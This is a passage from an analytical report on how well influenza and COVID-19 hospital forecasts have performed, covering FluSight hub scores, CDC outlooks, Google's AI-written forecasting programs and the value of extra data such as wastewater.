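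Comparisons with the baseline give a better picture of the whole field. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) found that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. Those totals include the baseline itself and FluSight's own ensemble, which beat the baseline in both seasons. Without them, 5 of the teams' 21 models beat the baseline in the first season and 11 of 16 in the second. In 2023–24, nine of 28 models did worse than the baseline, according to the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*.

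The performance of individual models varied widely between seasons. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, a simulation of transmission, scored slightly worse than the baseline in 2021–22 but had the best score in 2022–23. The ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the next, and only one model, CMU-TimeSeries, beat it in both.

The next table covers the ensemble's state-level forecasts over four seasons. The first two rows come from Mathis and colleagues, and the last two come from *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026).

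| Season | Ensemble's WIS ÷ baseline's | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 0.82 | 86% |
| 2022–23 | 0.77 | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 0.74 | 92% |
| 2024–25 | 0.60 | 91% |

Much of the latest improvement in the middle column came from the baseline getting worse. Admissions in 2024–25 changed quickly and had several peaks, which the baseline's flat forecast handles badly. Its average penalty rose from 57 the previous season to 125, while the ensemble's rose from 43 to 75. The ensemble was therefore further off than the year before, even though its relative score was the best of the four seasons. The higher coverage is better evidence of progress because it lasted through a turbulent season, but four seasons are too few to establish a trend.

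Frutos and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble improved when they gave more weight to models that had scored well over the previous two, four or six weeks. In the state forecasts, the best version of this method reduced the ensemble's penalty by 13% in 2022–23, 6% in 2023–24 and 4% in 2024–25. Even these small gains overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers could identify the best of the six versions only after each season. In the national forecasts for 2022–23, the three versions that used a weighted average had more than twice the penalty of the plain median.

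Recent scores were thus a weak guide to which model would be right next. This is some evidence that choosing the best model in advance isn't an easy way to improve forecasts, but a superintelligence could check each model's assumptions against the current outbreak, which this method didn't attempt.

### The turning points of 2025–26

For the 2025–26 season, 34 teams submitted forecasts from 53 models, 39 of which had enough forecasts to qualify for the CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). A model from Google ranked first. The ensemble ranked 7th and was one of 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

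Yet the ensemble's 50% and 95% prediction intervals both missed the main events of the season, the increase in late December and the fall in mid-January. National admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. Two years earlier, in 2023–24, the ensemble's 50% interval had missed the rise in November and the fall in January. The CDC explained the failures in both seasons in almost the same words.

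The forecasts keep missing at the same stage of the epidemic. In 2022–23, admissions rose sharply through October and November and peaked at 26,600 a week in early December. For one week in late November, the ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% intervals contained the outcome in only 29% of states and territories. At four weeks ahead, coverage in the season's worst week was 15%. Coverage in those weeks was far below the season's average of 81%.

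The 2025–26 evaluation also did not test whether teams could predict the start of the season, because the CDC collected the first forecasts on 22 November, after admissions had begun to rise in mid-November.

Practice may help less at turning points because forecasters see so few of them. A team can file thousands of forecasts in a season, but the country usually has only one or two peaks. The fifty states' peaks are not independent, because the same viruses reach them at around the same time. The peaks also differ from year to year. H3N2, one of the main influenza viruses, dominated in 2022–23 and 2025–26, while the seasons in between were more mixed (Mackay, 2026, *Did flu season start early in America?*). A superintelligence might learn more from each peak than a university team does, but it would have the same few peaks to learn from.

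### Peaks in Europe

European hubs have had similar results. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched RespiCast in 2023 to collect forecasts of respiratory illness one to four weeks ahead in 26 countries. Over two winters, its ensemble beat the baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026). Its prediction intervals were generally reliable but somewhat too narrow. Its advantage shrank in some weeks, probably because fewer teams took part, reports arrived late or the epidemic was changing.

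In 2024–25, a German hub combined up to eight models' forecasts of doctor visits and hospital admissions for respiratory infections. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that the forecasts were well calibrated overall and that most models beat simple benchmarks. But many of the predicted curves were too flat and turned down too early. For severe infections treated in hospital, the predicted decline began in late January, while the actual decline began in mid-February. The ensemble forecast was among the best but, unlike ensembles in earlier projects, did not consistently beat the individual models.

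Flat curves result partly from honest uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster knows that a wave will peak at 1,000 admissions but thinks the peak is equally likely to come in week 4, 5 or 6.

| | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the peak is in week 4 | 1,000 | 600 | 300 |
| If the peak is in week 5 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| If the peak is in week 6 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Median forecast | 600 | 600 | 600 |

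The median forecast is a flat line at 600, although every possible wave reaches 1,000. A reader who took the median for the expected course of the epidemic would conclude that the forecaster had missed the peak. The intervals are a fairer test because they should show that 1,000 is possible in any of the three weeks.

Many models predicted a downturn too early. Uncertainty about timing doesn't explain this, because forecasters who were merely unsure would err in both directions. The American COVID-19 case forecasts had the opposite problem, so no single correction would fix both.

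### Forecasting a whole season

Hospitals hire staff and order supplies months ahead, so forecasts for the next four weeks come too late for some decisions. In August 2024 and August 2025, the CDC published an outlook for the coming winter, covering COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). It bases them on expert judgement, past data and scenario models (*2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook*, 2026).

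In its August 2025 outlook, the CDC expected the combined peak in hospital admissions to be within 20% of the previous winter's. Moura (2025) reports in *CDC projects hospitalization burden for 2025–2026 respiratory season* that the agency had low to moderate confidence in this forecast. The results below, in weekly admissions per 100,000 people, come from the CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*.

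| Peak | 2024–25 | Expected for 2025–26 | Actual 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three diseases combined | 19.5 | Within 20% | 16.6 | −15% |
| COVID-19 | 4.2 | Within 20%, or higher | 2.0 | −52% |
| RSV | 3.9 | Within 20% | 3.0 | −23% |

The outlook was right about the total but badly wrong about COVID-19. The CDC describes the RSV peak as about 20% lower and counts it as consistent with the outlook, but by the CDC's own figures the drop was slightly larger. RSV peaked in late February, well after its usual peak in December or January. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus had expected all three diseases to peak in early January, according to its *Respiratory Outlook Update October 2025* (2025).

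A total is often easier to predict than its parts because some of the errors cancel. Suppose each of three diseases should cause 5 admissions per 100,000, and a typical error for each is 1.5, or 30%. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the total is

$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.6$$

This is only 17% of the expected total of 15. If all three errors go the same way, the benefit disappears and the typical error of the total is 4.5, or 30% again. Something like this happened in 2020, when precautions against COVID-19 suppressed influenza and other respiratory viruses at the same time.

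Cancellation explains only part of the CDC's success in 2025–26. Influenza accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of admissions in the week of the combined peak, so forecasts for the other two diseases could be far off without changing the total much. If COVID-19 had peaked at 4.2 again, the combined peak would have been 18.8, which is also within 20% of the previous year's, and the forecast would still have looked successful.

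The forecast of the total was also easy to make. It put this winter's peak close to last winter's, much as the hubs' baseline puts each week close to the week before. A forecast of the total is useful for planning beds, which can take a patient with any of the three diseases, but less useful for ordering vaccines and drugs, which each work against only one.

The CDC lists several possible reasons for the COVID-19 miss. A large summer wave may have left many people immune, no new immune-evading variant had spread widely, infections may have become milder, and hospitals may have tested or reported less. Some of this error looks avoidable. The summer wave peaked in early September, after the August outlook, but in December the CDC still expected a winter peak similar to the previous year's. A better reasoner might have given more weight to the immunity from that wave. But even months afterwards,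 the CDC could not say how much each factor had contributed, which suggests that the available data would have left any forecaster with a wide range of possible outcomes.

### The early start of 2026–27

The current American influenza season began unusually early. Positive tests, emergency visits and hospitalizations began rising in late August and early September, according to ABC News' *Flu hospitalization rate at highest level for this time of year* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review reported that by 17 October the cumulative hospitalization rate was 2.1 per 100,000, ten times the rate a year earlier and the highest for that date since at least 2010–11. Nearly all the viruses are H1N1, and researchers have linked the early start to a mutation that may help the virus evade existing immunity.

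No public forecast seems to have predicted the early start. *Outbreak Outlook* described influenza as "low but stirring" in mid-September (Rivers, 2026), but the rise had already begun. FluSight could not have given a warning in the spring, because its forecasts look only a few weeks ahead and its previous round had ended in May. The CDC had published a season outlook in August in each of the two previous years, but appears not to have done so this time. The early start is therefore a gap in the record and doesn't count as a scored failure.

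Forecasters can also infer little about how severe a season will be from how it starts. In seven seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25, the cumulative rate by mid-October was 0.2 per 100,000, yet estimated hospitalizations for the whole season ranged from 280,000 to 710,000. The season with the next-highest October rate, 2022–23, had an estimated 340,000, fewer than in six of those seven. Forecasters would also use data on the viruses, vaccination and immunity, which might narrow the range considerably.

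FluSight's current forecasts give wide ranges. In the CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) of 20 November, the forecast for the week ending 5 December was 9,200 to 36,100 hospital admissions. Ten days later, the CDC forecast 10,900 to 41,400 for the week ending 12 December. The top of each range is nearly four times the bottom, and the second range runs from about a quarter of the previous season's peak to about the peak itself. This width may be justified, given how often narrower intervals have failed when flu was rising, but a hospital would need very different numbers of staff at the two ends.

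### Can the CDC now predict surges earlier?

In October 2026 the CDC launched a website with local forecasts of respiratory viruses. The agency said its new tool identifies state peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches, and community peaks up to a week and a half earlier (WSB-TV, *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever*, 2026).

The improvement is plausible. The tool uses estimates of epidemic trends, which the CDC bases on the reproduction number, R, according to its *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season*. Hospital admissions peak later than infections because people take time to become seriously ill, so a good estimate of R could show that infections are falling while admissions are still rising. Case counts gave forecasts of COVID-19 deaths the same kind of advantage, which depends on a change that has already happened. Recognising a peak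 in infections two weeks sooner would help hospitals, but it is a smaller achievement than predicting the surge before it starts.

There is little public evidence for the tool. WSB-TV's article cites no evaluation and does not specify which earlier approaches the CDC used for comparison. The CDC does not appear to have published an evaluation either. False alarms matter as much as weeks gained, because a tool can identify every peak early by announcing one whenever growth slows. In a season with several peaks, like 2024–25, such a tool would have led hospitals to think the worst was over before another rise. A fair test would need an archive of the tool's dated estimates, including the wrong ones, scored the way FluSight scores its teams.

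## How much has AI improved epidemic forecasts?

So far AI has made epidemic forecasts somewhat better. In the best-documented test, a Google system forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions with about 10% less error than the hub's ensemble. A Google model then ranked first among the 2025–26 influenza forecasts, though a rank doesn't show how large the improvement was.

The COVID-19 test comes closest to an experiment in adding intelligence while the data stay much the same. Google's system used only past hospital admissions and each state's population, so any improvement had to come mainly from better use of those counts.

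### How Google's system works

The system is called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), and Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. A language model writes a program to forecast how many people will go to hospital, rather than forecasting the number itself, and ERA improves the program by trial and error.

The researchers start by giving the language model a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, which for epidemics is the WIS. The language model writes a program, and a computer runs it on past weeks and calculates its score. The language model then receives the program and its score and writes a changed version, which the computer also scores. Each COVID-19 run went through about 2,000 programs.

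ERA has to decide which program to change next. Always choosing the best one would be a mistake, because changes to it may have stopped helping while a slightly worse program still has room to improve. The search therefore picks the program with the highest value of

$$r + \frac{c}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V}$$

Here *r* is the program's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and *n* is the number of programs so far. *V* counts the program and every version descended from it, and *N* is the sum of *V* over all programs. Aygün and colleagues set the constant *c* to 1.

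Suppose there are 100 programs and *N* is 400. The best program has a rank of 1 and a *V* of 40, so its value is 1 + 0.005 = 1.005. Another program has a rank of 0.92 but no descendants, so its *V* is 1 and its value is 0.92 + 0.10 = 1.02. This is higher, so the search works on the second program next. Each new version of it raises its *V* and shrinks its bonus, so if the new versions turn out badly, the search goes back to the best program.

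The researchers can also add a description of a published method to ERA's instructions, or have a language model compare two methods and then tell ERA to combine the best parts of both. Many of ERA's successful COVID-19 programs came from these combinations.

In a search this large, it is easy to mistake luck for skill. If 2,000 equally good programs had scores that differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of them would look more than 3 points better than it was. The effect is smaller in practice, because programs that forecast the same weeks tend to make similar errors. To guard against this bias, Aygün and colleagues had ERA pick the program that scored best over the previous six weeks, then use it to forecast weeks that had played no part in the choice. For each new forecasting period, the six-week window moved forward and the search began again.

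### The retrospective test on COVID-19

Aygün and colleagues released their results in September 2025. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts averaged a WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble. ERA also scored better than the ensemble in most states.

This gain is real progress by the standards of the field. The ensemble is hard to beat over a whole season, and Frutos and colleagues gained only 4% to 13% when they reweighted the influenza ensemble using recent scores. But ERA had the advantage of using admission figures as they stood on 1 May 2025, after hospitals had sent in late reports and corrections, while the hub's teams had only the figures available each week. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge this difference but did not measure its effect.

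In a separate experiment, the researchers tested dozens of forecasting strategies against the ensemble, and 14 beat it. This is limited evidence of an improvement, because the comparison covered only three reference dates, from 5 to 19 April 2025. With 52 states and territories and four horizons, that makes 624 predictions, but they cover at most six weeks, all in spring. With so many strategies tested over such a short period, a few would probably have beaten the ensemble by luck.

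Aygün and colleagues also asked ERA to rebuild eight models that other teams had submitted to the hub, using only the teams' brief public descriptions. Six of the eight copies scored better than the originals. The two that scored worse were copies of models that had used outside data ERA did not have. This suggests that some of the teams' error came from how they had written their software, which greater intelligence would fix, though the revised figures must have helped the copies too.

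Only one of those eight copies beat the ensemble, whereas 10 of 26 combinations did. The other three successful strategies came from ideas proposed by Google's AI research tools. Two human-made models appeared most often in the successful combinations, one that forecasts from the usual pattern for the time of year and one that uses the counts of the last six weeks. ERA therefore succeeded largely by finding better mixtures of seasonal averages and recent trends. Some combinations included a model of disease transmission, but the results don't suggest that ERA found a new early sign of a wave.

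### The live test

Google tested its forecasts live, which removes the advantage of hindsight. It began submitting influenza forecasts when the CDC's challenge opened in November 2025 and soon joined the CDC's hubs for COVID-19 and RSV, according to Google Research (2026). It submitted forecasts every week for every state, up to four weeks ahead.

In September 2026 the CDC ranked Google's model first for influenza admissions among the 39 models it evaluated. Shamsi (2026), who helps lead Google's project, announced the result in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), also of Google, had already reported in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy over the season for all three diseases.

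Google came first in its first season against teams with up to a decade of practice, which is a notable result. Its good performance on three diseases makes luck a less likely explanation, although all three sets of forecasts used the same method and covered the same winter. In April there was no public leaderboard for RSV, so Google relied on its own analysis for that disease. The influenza and COVID-19 leaderboards that Google Research cites belong to Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician who organises forecast hubs and is a consultant on Google's project. This conflict of interest matters less for influenza now that the CDC has also ranked Google first in its own evaluation.

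A model can rank first by 1% or by 30%, so measuring the gain requires comparing its relative WIS with those of the ensemble and the runner-up. The choice of score can also change the ranking. Google Research ranked forecasts by a WIS calculated on the logarithms of the counts. On that scale, forecasting 200 admissions when 100 occur is about as bad as forecasting 2,000 when 1,000 occur, so small states count for more than they do in the ordinary WIS.

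The rank of another AI model, Influpaint, depended heavily on the measure used. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports three seasons of its live results. Influpaint uses a diffusion model, the type of AI best known for generating images, to fill in the coming weeks of a season much as an image editor fills in the missing part of a picture. In 2024–25 it ranked first of 36 models by average WIS but 11th by relative WIS, at 0.71, possibly because the two measures treat skipped weeks differently. The ranking left out the FluSight ensemble.

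Ranking first for the season is also weak evidence that Google's model predicted the turning points well. According to the CDC's evaluation, the FluSight ensemble missed the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. Google's model could have missed them too and still ranked first. Suppose the ensemble's penalty averages 40 in 20 ordinary weeks and 200 in five weeks when the trend turns, for a season average of 72.

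| | Ordinary weeks | Turning weeks | Season average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 40 | 200 | 72 |
| Better only in ordinary weeks | 32 | 200 | 65.6 |
| Better only at turning points | 40 | 168 | 65.6 |

Both of the better models would beat the ensemble by 9%, but the one that improved at the turning points would help a hospital much more.

Google's model may have predicted the turns even though the ensemble missed them. The ensemble forecast is the median of several dozen models' forecasts, including Google's, so one correct model would hardly have moved it. A fair test would compare Google's dated forecasts with the ensemble's for those few weeks alone.

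### Other AI models

Epidemic forecasters have used machine learning for years. Hines and colleagues found no consistent advantage for it in ten seasons of FluSight, and newer designs have had uneven results. Influpaint ranked 10th of 17 by relative WIS in 2022–23 and 20th of 27 the next season, when its score of 1.10 was worse than the baseline's. Its 50% intervals were badly overconfident that season, containing only 29% of outcomes.

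The model then rose to 11th of 36 in 2024–25. Its developers credit better training data and a better way of fitting the model to the current season. The fall from 1.10 to 0.71 overstates the improvement because the baseline did unusually badly that year, but that can't explain the rise in rank. Influpaint's history is a reason not to judge a new method by its first season, good or bad.

Language models seem to be less useful when they make the numerical forecasts themselves. Methods based on large language models did worse than numerical forecasters in a comparison by Jafari, Fox and colleagues, according to PulseAugur's AI-written summary, *Time Series Models Evaluated for US Influenza Forecasting*. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, were reliable when applied directly to the numbers. Training them first on other data helped most with forecasts further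 ahead, especially if that data resembled the course of influenza.

This is compatible with ERA's success. Language models learn mostly from text, and a column of weekly counts contains little of it. They have had much more training in writing and correcting programs, which can then do the arithmetic. A poor result from one way of using a language model is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do for forecasting in general.

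*A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) targets turning points directly, using machine learning to predict when outbreaks of several respiratory diseases will begin. It combines surveillance reports, which run one to two weeks behind events, with Google search trends. Any success would reflect the search data as well as the AI, so this is a less clean test of intelligence than ERA's.

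### Human judgement

Human judgement is another source of intelligence that forecasters can apply to the same public data. In the German and Polish study, for example, the entry based on human judgement adapted faster than many models to the German restrictions of November 2020.

Metaculus forecasters did well on some questions about the 2025–26 season. In Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update November 2025* (2025), they predicted that H3N2 would make up 82.7% of influenza A viruses, with a 50% interval from 69.9% to 91.7%. The result was 86.6%, according to Metaculus' *What proportions of influenza A subtype sequences will CDC report*. Early samples had probably shown by late November that H3N2 was dominant, which made the question easier.

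Their COVID-19 forecast was more impressive. In Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update December 2025* (2025), forecasters expected mild seasons for both COVID-19 and RSV. Both winter peaks were lower than the year before, whereas the CDC had expected a COVID-19 peak like the last one. The forecasters and the CDC had much the same public information, so better judgement could have removed at least part of the CDC's error.

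The forecasters did much worse on measles. In November their median for 2026 was 959 US cases, with a 50% interval from 464 to 2,261. The median was close to the rate at the time, which was about 20 cases a week, or roughly 1,040 a year. They raised their estimate to 1,396 in December. By the time of Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update February 2026* (2026), the US had already had 1,136 cases, more than the November median for the whole year. The new estimate was over 5,000, more than twice the top of the November interval.

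The forecasters could not have known in November which outbreaks would grow, but they could have used a wider interval to allow for how quickly measles cases can multiply. These results don't establish whether people or AI systems are better at forecasting epidemics, because three or four questions are far too few to measure anyone's skill and Metaculus's forecasters answered different questions from Google's model.

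### Is there little left to gain?

A modest gain from AI could mean that current forecasts are close to the best attainable score, or that the methods are still immature. The COVID-19 result fits both explanations. If the best average WIS attainable from the admission counts was 25, ERA's reduction from 29 to 26 removed three of the four points of avoidable error. If the best attainable was 10, ERA removed three of 19 points, and a much more intelligent system could still do far better.

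Aygün and colleagues provide some evidence on this in a later version of their work. They gave ERA the same influenza forecasting task with five language models. For each model, they compared ERA's search, limited to 128 programs, with the best of 1,000 independent attempts. The table shows the WIS for each.

| Language model | Best of 1,000 attempts | ERA's search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.6 | 93.1 |
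| Mistral Medium | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4 | 72.7 |

Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while keeping the same data and search, reduced the penalty by 22%. This supports the view that the methods were immature. The COVID-19 experiments all used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the five language models on this task, so a newer one might have widened ERA's lead over the ensemble.

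The main weakness of this comparison is that the scores come from the validation data, the same weeks that ERA used to choose its programs. A more capable language model may be better both at finding real patterns and at finding programs that happen to suit those weeks. Each figure is also the best of three runs. Only forecasts of new weeks could show how much of the 22% would last.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished within 2 points of each other, but this is weak evidence that scores are levelling off. Repeated runs typically differ by about a point, and by much more for GPT-5, so the gap between the two models means little. Two language models of similar ability would also probably get similar scores, however far they were from the best possible score.

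Other results suggest that the data limit how accurate forecasts can be. ERA's best COVID-19 programs relied heavily on seasonal averages and recent trends, and many kinds of forecasts have failed at the same stage of an epidemic. If admission counts contain no sign of a turn until it has begun, better programs will still miss it. But ERA searched only for programs that use those counts. A superintelligence would probably look for other evidence and ask why this winter differs from the last, and ERA's results don't show how much that would help.

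Several tests could separate the two explanations:

- **Better AI with fixed data.** Researchers could run the same search with successive language models, give each the same data, and score them on live forecasts over several seasons. If the penalty keeps falling, the earlier forecasts were not near the floor. If it stops falling while the language models keep improving at other tasks, the data are more likely to be the limit.
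- **Better data with fixed AI.** They could also keep the language model the same and add a new source of data. A large gain here, alongside little gain from better language models, would mean that forecasters mostly lack information.
- **Predictable errors.** A forecaster at the best attainable score makes errors that nobody could have predicted from the same information. If a simple rule, such as widening the intervals whenever admissions grow quickly, reliably improves the forecasts of future seasons, then they were not at the floor.
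- **Simulated epidemics.** Researchers could give an AI system only the weekly counts from a simulated epidemic, for which they can estimate the best attainable score, and see how close it gets. A system that falls well short there is probably leaving something unused in real data too. One that reaches the floor has shown only that it can handle epidemics that follow the simulation's rules.

The live tests need to run for several winters because each winter has so few turning points, and Google's first place in 2025–26 covers only one season. If its model keeps winning, and its advantage is largest in the weeks when the trend turns, that would be good evidence that human forecasters had been missing something in the data they already had.

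## How much does more data help?

Extra data usually improve epidemic forecasts modestly. Researchers have tested this by adding one data source to a simple model and measuring how much its score changed. The gains were least reliable when an epidemic was growing or about to peak. Even a perfect count of current infections would probably help for only a few weeks.

### Late, partial and changing counts

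Infections enter the official figures late. People take days to fall ill, get tested or reach a hospital, and the reports can take another week or two.

The figures also miss many infections. Someone with a mild illness may never see a doctor, and a positive COVID-19 test at home usually left no official record.

Officials then revise what they have published. In *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019) found that the first published figures for doctor visits with influenza-like illness later changed by up to 25% in either direction. Even tiny revisions can change when a season appears to have peaked. In May 2015, the figures for the region that includes New York showed the past season peaking in late January, at 5.22% of visits. Later figures put the peak in late December, at 5.25%.

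### Tests of extra data

*Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) compared a model that predicted COVID-19 cases from the current case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier with versions that each added one of five indicators. Three indicators came from medical insurance claims, one from a survey asking people whether they knew anyone ill nearby, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste. The models forecast cases one to three weeks ahead in 306 American hospital regions from June to December 2020 and, wherever possible, used only the figures available on each forecast date.

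Four of the five indicators improved the average forecast, and the fifth made almost no difference. The gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the indicators with random noise, so it came from the data. But it was small. Even counting the contribution of past cases, the best models had about 20% less error than the baseline at short horizons and about 10% less at three weeks.

The indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling, because they tended to lead case counts by more than during rises. When cases were rising, only the Google search data improved the average forecast. The researchers used that data as if it were available immediately, but in 2020 Google published it at least a week late.

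Case counts gave forecasters a useful early sign of COVID-19 deaths. In *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether case counts also help forecast hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. For each type of data, they tried 56 versions of a model, chose the best using forecasts from December 2020 to June 2021, and tested it on the following year. The table shows the average WIS.

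| Data used | California, selection period | California, test year | Massachusetts, selection period | Massachusetts, test year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past admissions only | 124.8 | 130.0 | 19.6 | 26.4 |
| Plus cases by date of report | 114.1 | 130.2 | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| Plus cases by date of test | 104.8 | 141.3 | 17.2 | 29.2 |

Of the data added to the model, cases sorted by test date gave the best forecasts in the selection period and the worst in the test year. In Massachusetts, most of the added error came from two weeks near the peak of the Omicron wave. On 3 January 2022, the model that included these cases forecast 1,559 admissions for 31 January. The model using only past admissions forecast 441, and the actual number was 198.

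The same kind of data had helped at the start of the Delta wave. In July 2021, the Californian model forecast 458 admissions for a day four weeks later using past admissions alone, and 699 when it also used test dates. The actual number was 976. Test dates showed the trend sooner, which improved forecasts while the trend continued but made them worse when it was about to reverse.

Better reasoning could have prevented some of the Omicron error. An epidemiologist would probably have doubted the model's forecast of more than 83,000 new cases a day in Massachusetts by the end of January, which is over 1% of the state's population.

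Case counts also gave much less warning of admissions than of deaths. Cases sorted by test date matched admissions best when shifted by three or four days, and cases sorted by report date when shifted by a day or less. In Massachusetts in summer 2022, admissions began to rise before cases did. Reich and colleagues concluded that case counts are not an "easy win". They used fully revised figures, so forecasters working in real time would probably have gained even less.

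Emergency-department visits look more promising. In *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, Shemetov and Weber (2025) describe a Carnegie Mellon University team's influenza and COVID-19 models. The team tried adding data on emergency visits, Google searches about symptoms, and wastewater to a model of hospital admissions, and emergency visits improved the score most. The evidence comes from one winter, and the team had only two earlier seasons of usable data. It also scored its models as they stood at the end of the season, after many adjustments. In the influenza forecasts the team actually submitted, most of the error came around the peak.

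### Wastewater

Infected people shed virus into sewers whether or not they get tested, so wastewater can reveal infections that case counts miss. An analysis of 189 American treatment plants, cited in *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025), found that virus levels led hospital admissions by 2 to 12 days. *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19* (2023) reports a lead of ten days and finds that wastewater data predicted admissions better than case data did.

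Past admissions are a harder standard to beat because they already contain much of the trend. *EpiFlow* used that standard for COVID-19 in Virginia, with wastewater samples from 36 treatment plants between October 2021 and December 2023. It tested two methods, one that forecast wastewater levels first and fed them into a model of admissions, and one that modelled wastewater and admissions jointly so that each could help predict the other. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the outcome four weeks ahead.

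| Phase | Past admissions only | Wastewater as an input | Wastewater modelled jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 43% | 44% | 66% |
| Plateau | 64% | 32% | 82% |
| Decline | 56% | 43% | 73% |

The joint model's coverage in surges improved greatly but was still far from 95%. The other model had the same wastewater data and gained almost nothing in surges, so the value of the data depended heavily on how the researchers used them. McDonald and colleagues doubted that more sophisticated models would get more than modest gains from extra data, and the joint model's improvement counts against that view.

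The joint model's coverage also rose by 17 or 18 points in plateaus and declines, when there was no surge to warn of, so part of its advantage probably came from better intervals rather than an early signal. Wastewater usually led admissions by one or two weeks in surges, but at other times the relationship weakened or reversed. When the researchers simulated reporting delays of one and two weeks, the joint model lost some of its advantage but still beat the model without wastewater.

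Results elsewhere are mixed. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* found that wastewater data did not significantly improve forecasts seven days ahead. The short horizon may explain part of the difference from Virginia, because past admissions predict the next week's admissions well. *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, a review, describes a model of COVID-19 cases that beat a naive forecast by 21% at one site and by a negligible amount at another.

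In the talk *Lessons from wastewater*, Olesen (2023), a modeller at the CDC, argued that a model using only wastewater data would not demonstrably beat judging the trend in hospitalizations by eye. Olesen was more hopeful about combining wastewater with other data.

### Google Flu Trends

A large dataset can make forecasts worse if its relationship to the disease changes. Google Flu Trends estimated current influenza levels from how often people searched for related terms. It worked well at first, then overestimated influenza for several seasons, and Google stopped publishing the estimates. People search for flu symptoms when they are worried as well as when they are ill, so the number of searches per illness can change.

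*Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting* measured the effect of adding Google's estimates to a model based on the CDC's figures. In 2012–13, when Google greatly overestimated the peak, adding them raised the model's average error from 0.30 to 0.45. They made no difference in 2011–12 and reduced the error slightly in 2013–14.

The searches still contained useful information. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (Preis and Moat, 2014) combined Google's estimates with past influenza levels in a model that adapted over time, which reduced the error in estimates of current influenza by 16% to 53%. A superintelligence would probably notice a change in the relationship between searches and illness sooner than Google did, but it would still need some reliable counts of illness to compare the searches with.

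### Forecasting the revisions

Forecasters can recover some accuracy without a new source of data by predicting how officials will revise the latest figures. Suppose a state's first weekly report usually includes 80% of the admissions it will eventually count. If the first report shows 800, the best estimate of the final count is 1,000. If first reports have ranged from 70% to 90% complete, the final count will probably be between about 890 and 1,140.

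Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, developed a more detailed version of this method that accounts for the day of the week, the current level of disease and the size of recent revisions. For COVID-19 cases in Massachusetts, the uncorrected figures one day after the event were wrong by a factor of about 13 on average, and the correction reduced the error to about 13%. For the share of insurance claims that involved COVID-19, the correction reduced the error in the first reports from about 57% to 17%.

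The method did worse during the Omicron wave, when reporting patterns changed abruptly. Its corrections also matter less as reports come in, and Massachusetts received over 90% of its case reports within a week.

Tang and colleagues scored estimates of the present, so their results don't show how much forecasts of future weeks would improve. McDonald and colleagues found that fully revised data improved scores by up to 10%, which is roughly the most that perfect corrections could have improved their models' scores. To estimate the same limit, Shemetov and Weber gave one of their models the revised admission figures, and it generally beat all the others by a good margin.

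Google's ERA system used revised figures, and these results suggest that the revisions alone could explain a good part of its 10% lead over the COVID-19 hub's ensemble. However, McDonald and colleagues studied cases in 2020, while ERA forecast hospital admissions in 2024–25.

### Perfect knowledge of the present

All these sources help mainly by improving estimates of current infections, so their benefits overlap. However many of them a model uses, better knowledge of current infections can't improve its forecasts more than perfect knowledge would.

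Osthus and colleagues estimated such a limit for influenza. Their model forecast doctor visits one to four weeks past the latest official figure, as well as the start, timing and height of the season's peak. The official figures lagged by a week. One version of the model left that week blank, a second filled it with an estimate from Google searches, and a third used the CDC's final figure, which would not have been available at the time. The researchers ran all three over five seasons and scored them by skill, which is roughly the typical probability that a forecast assigned to outcomes at or near the correct one.

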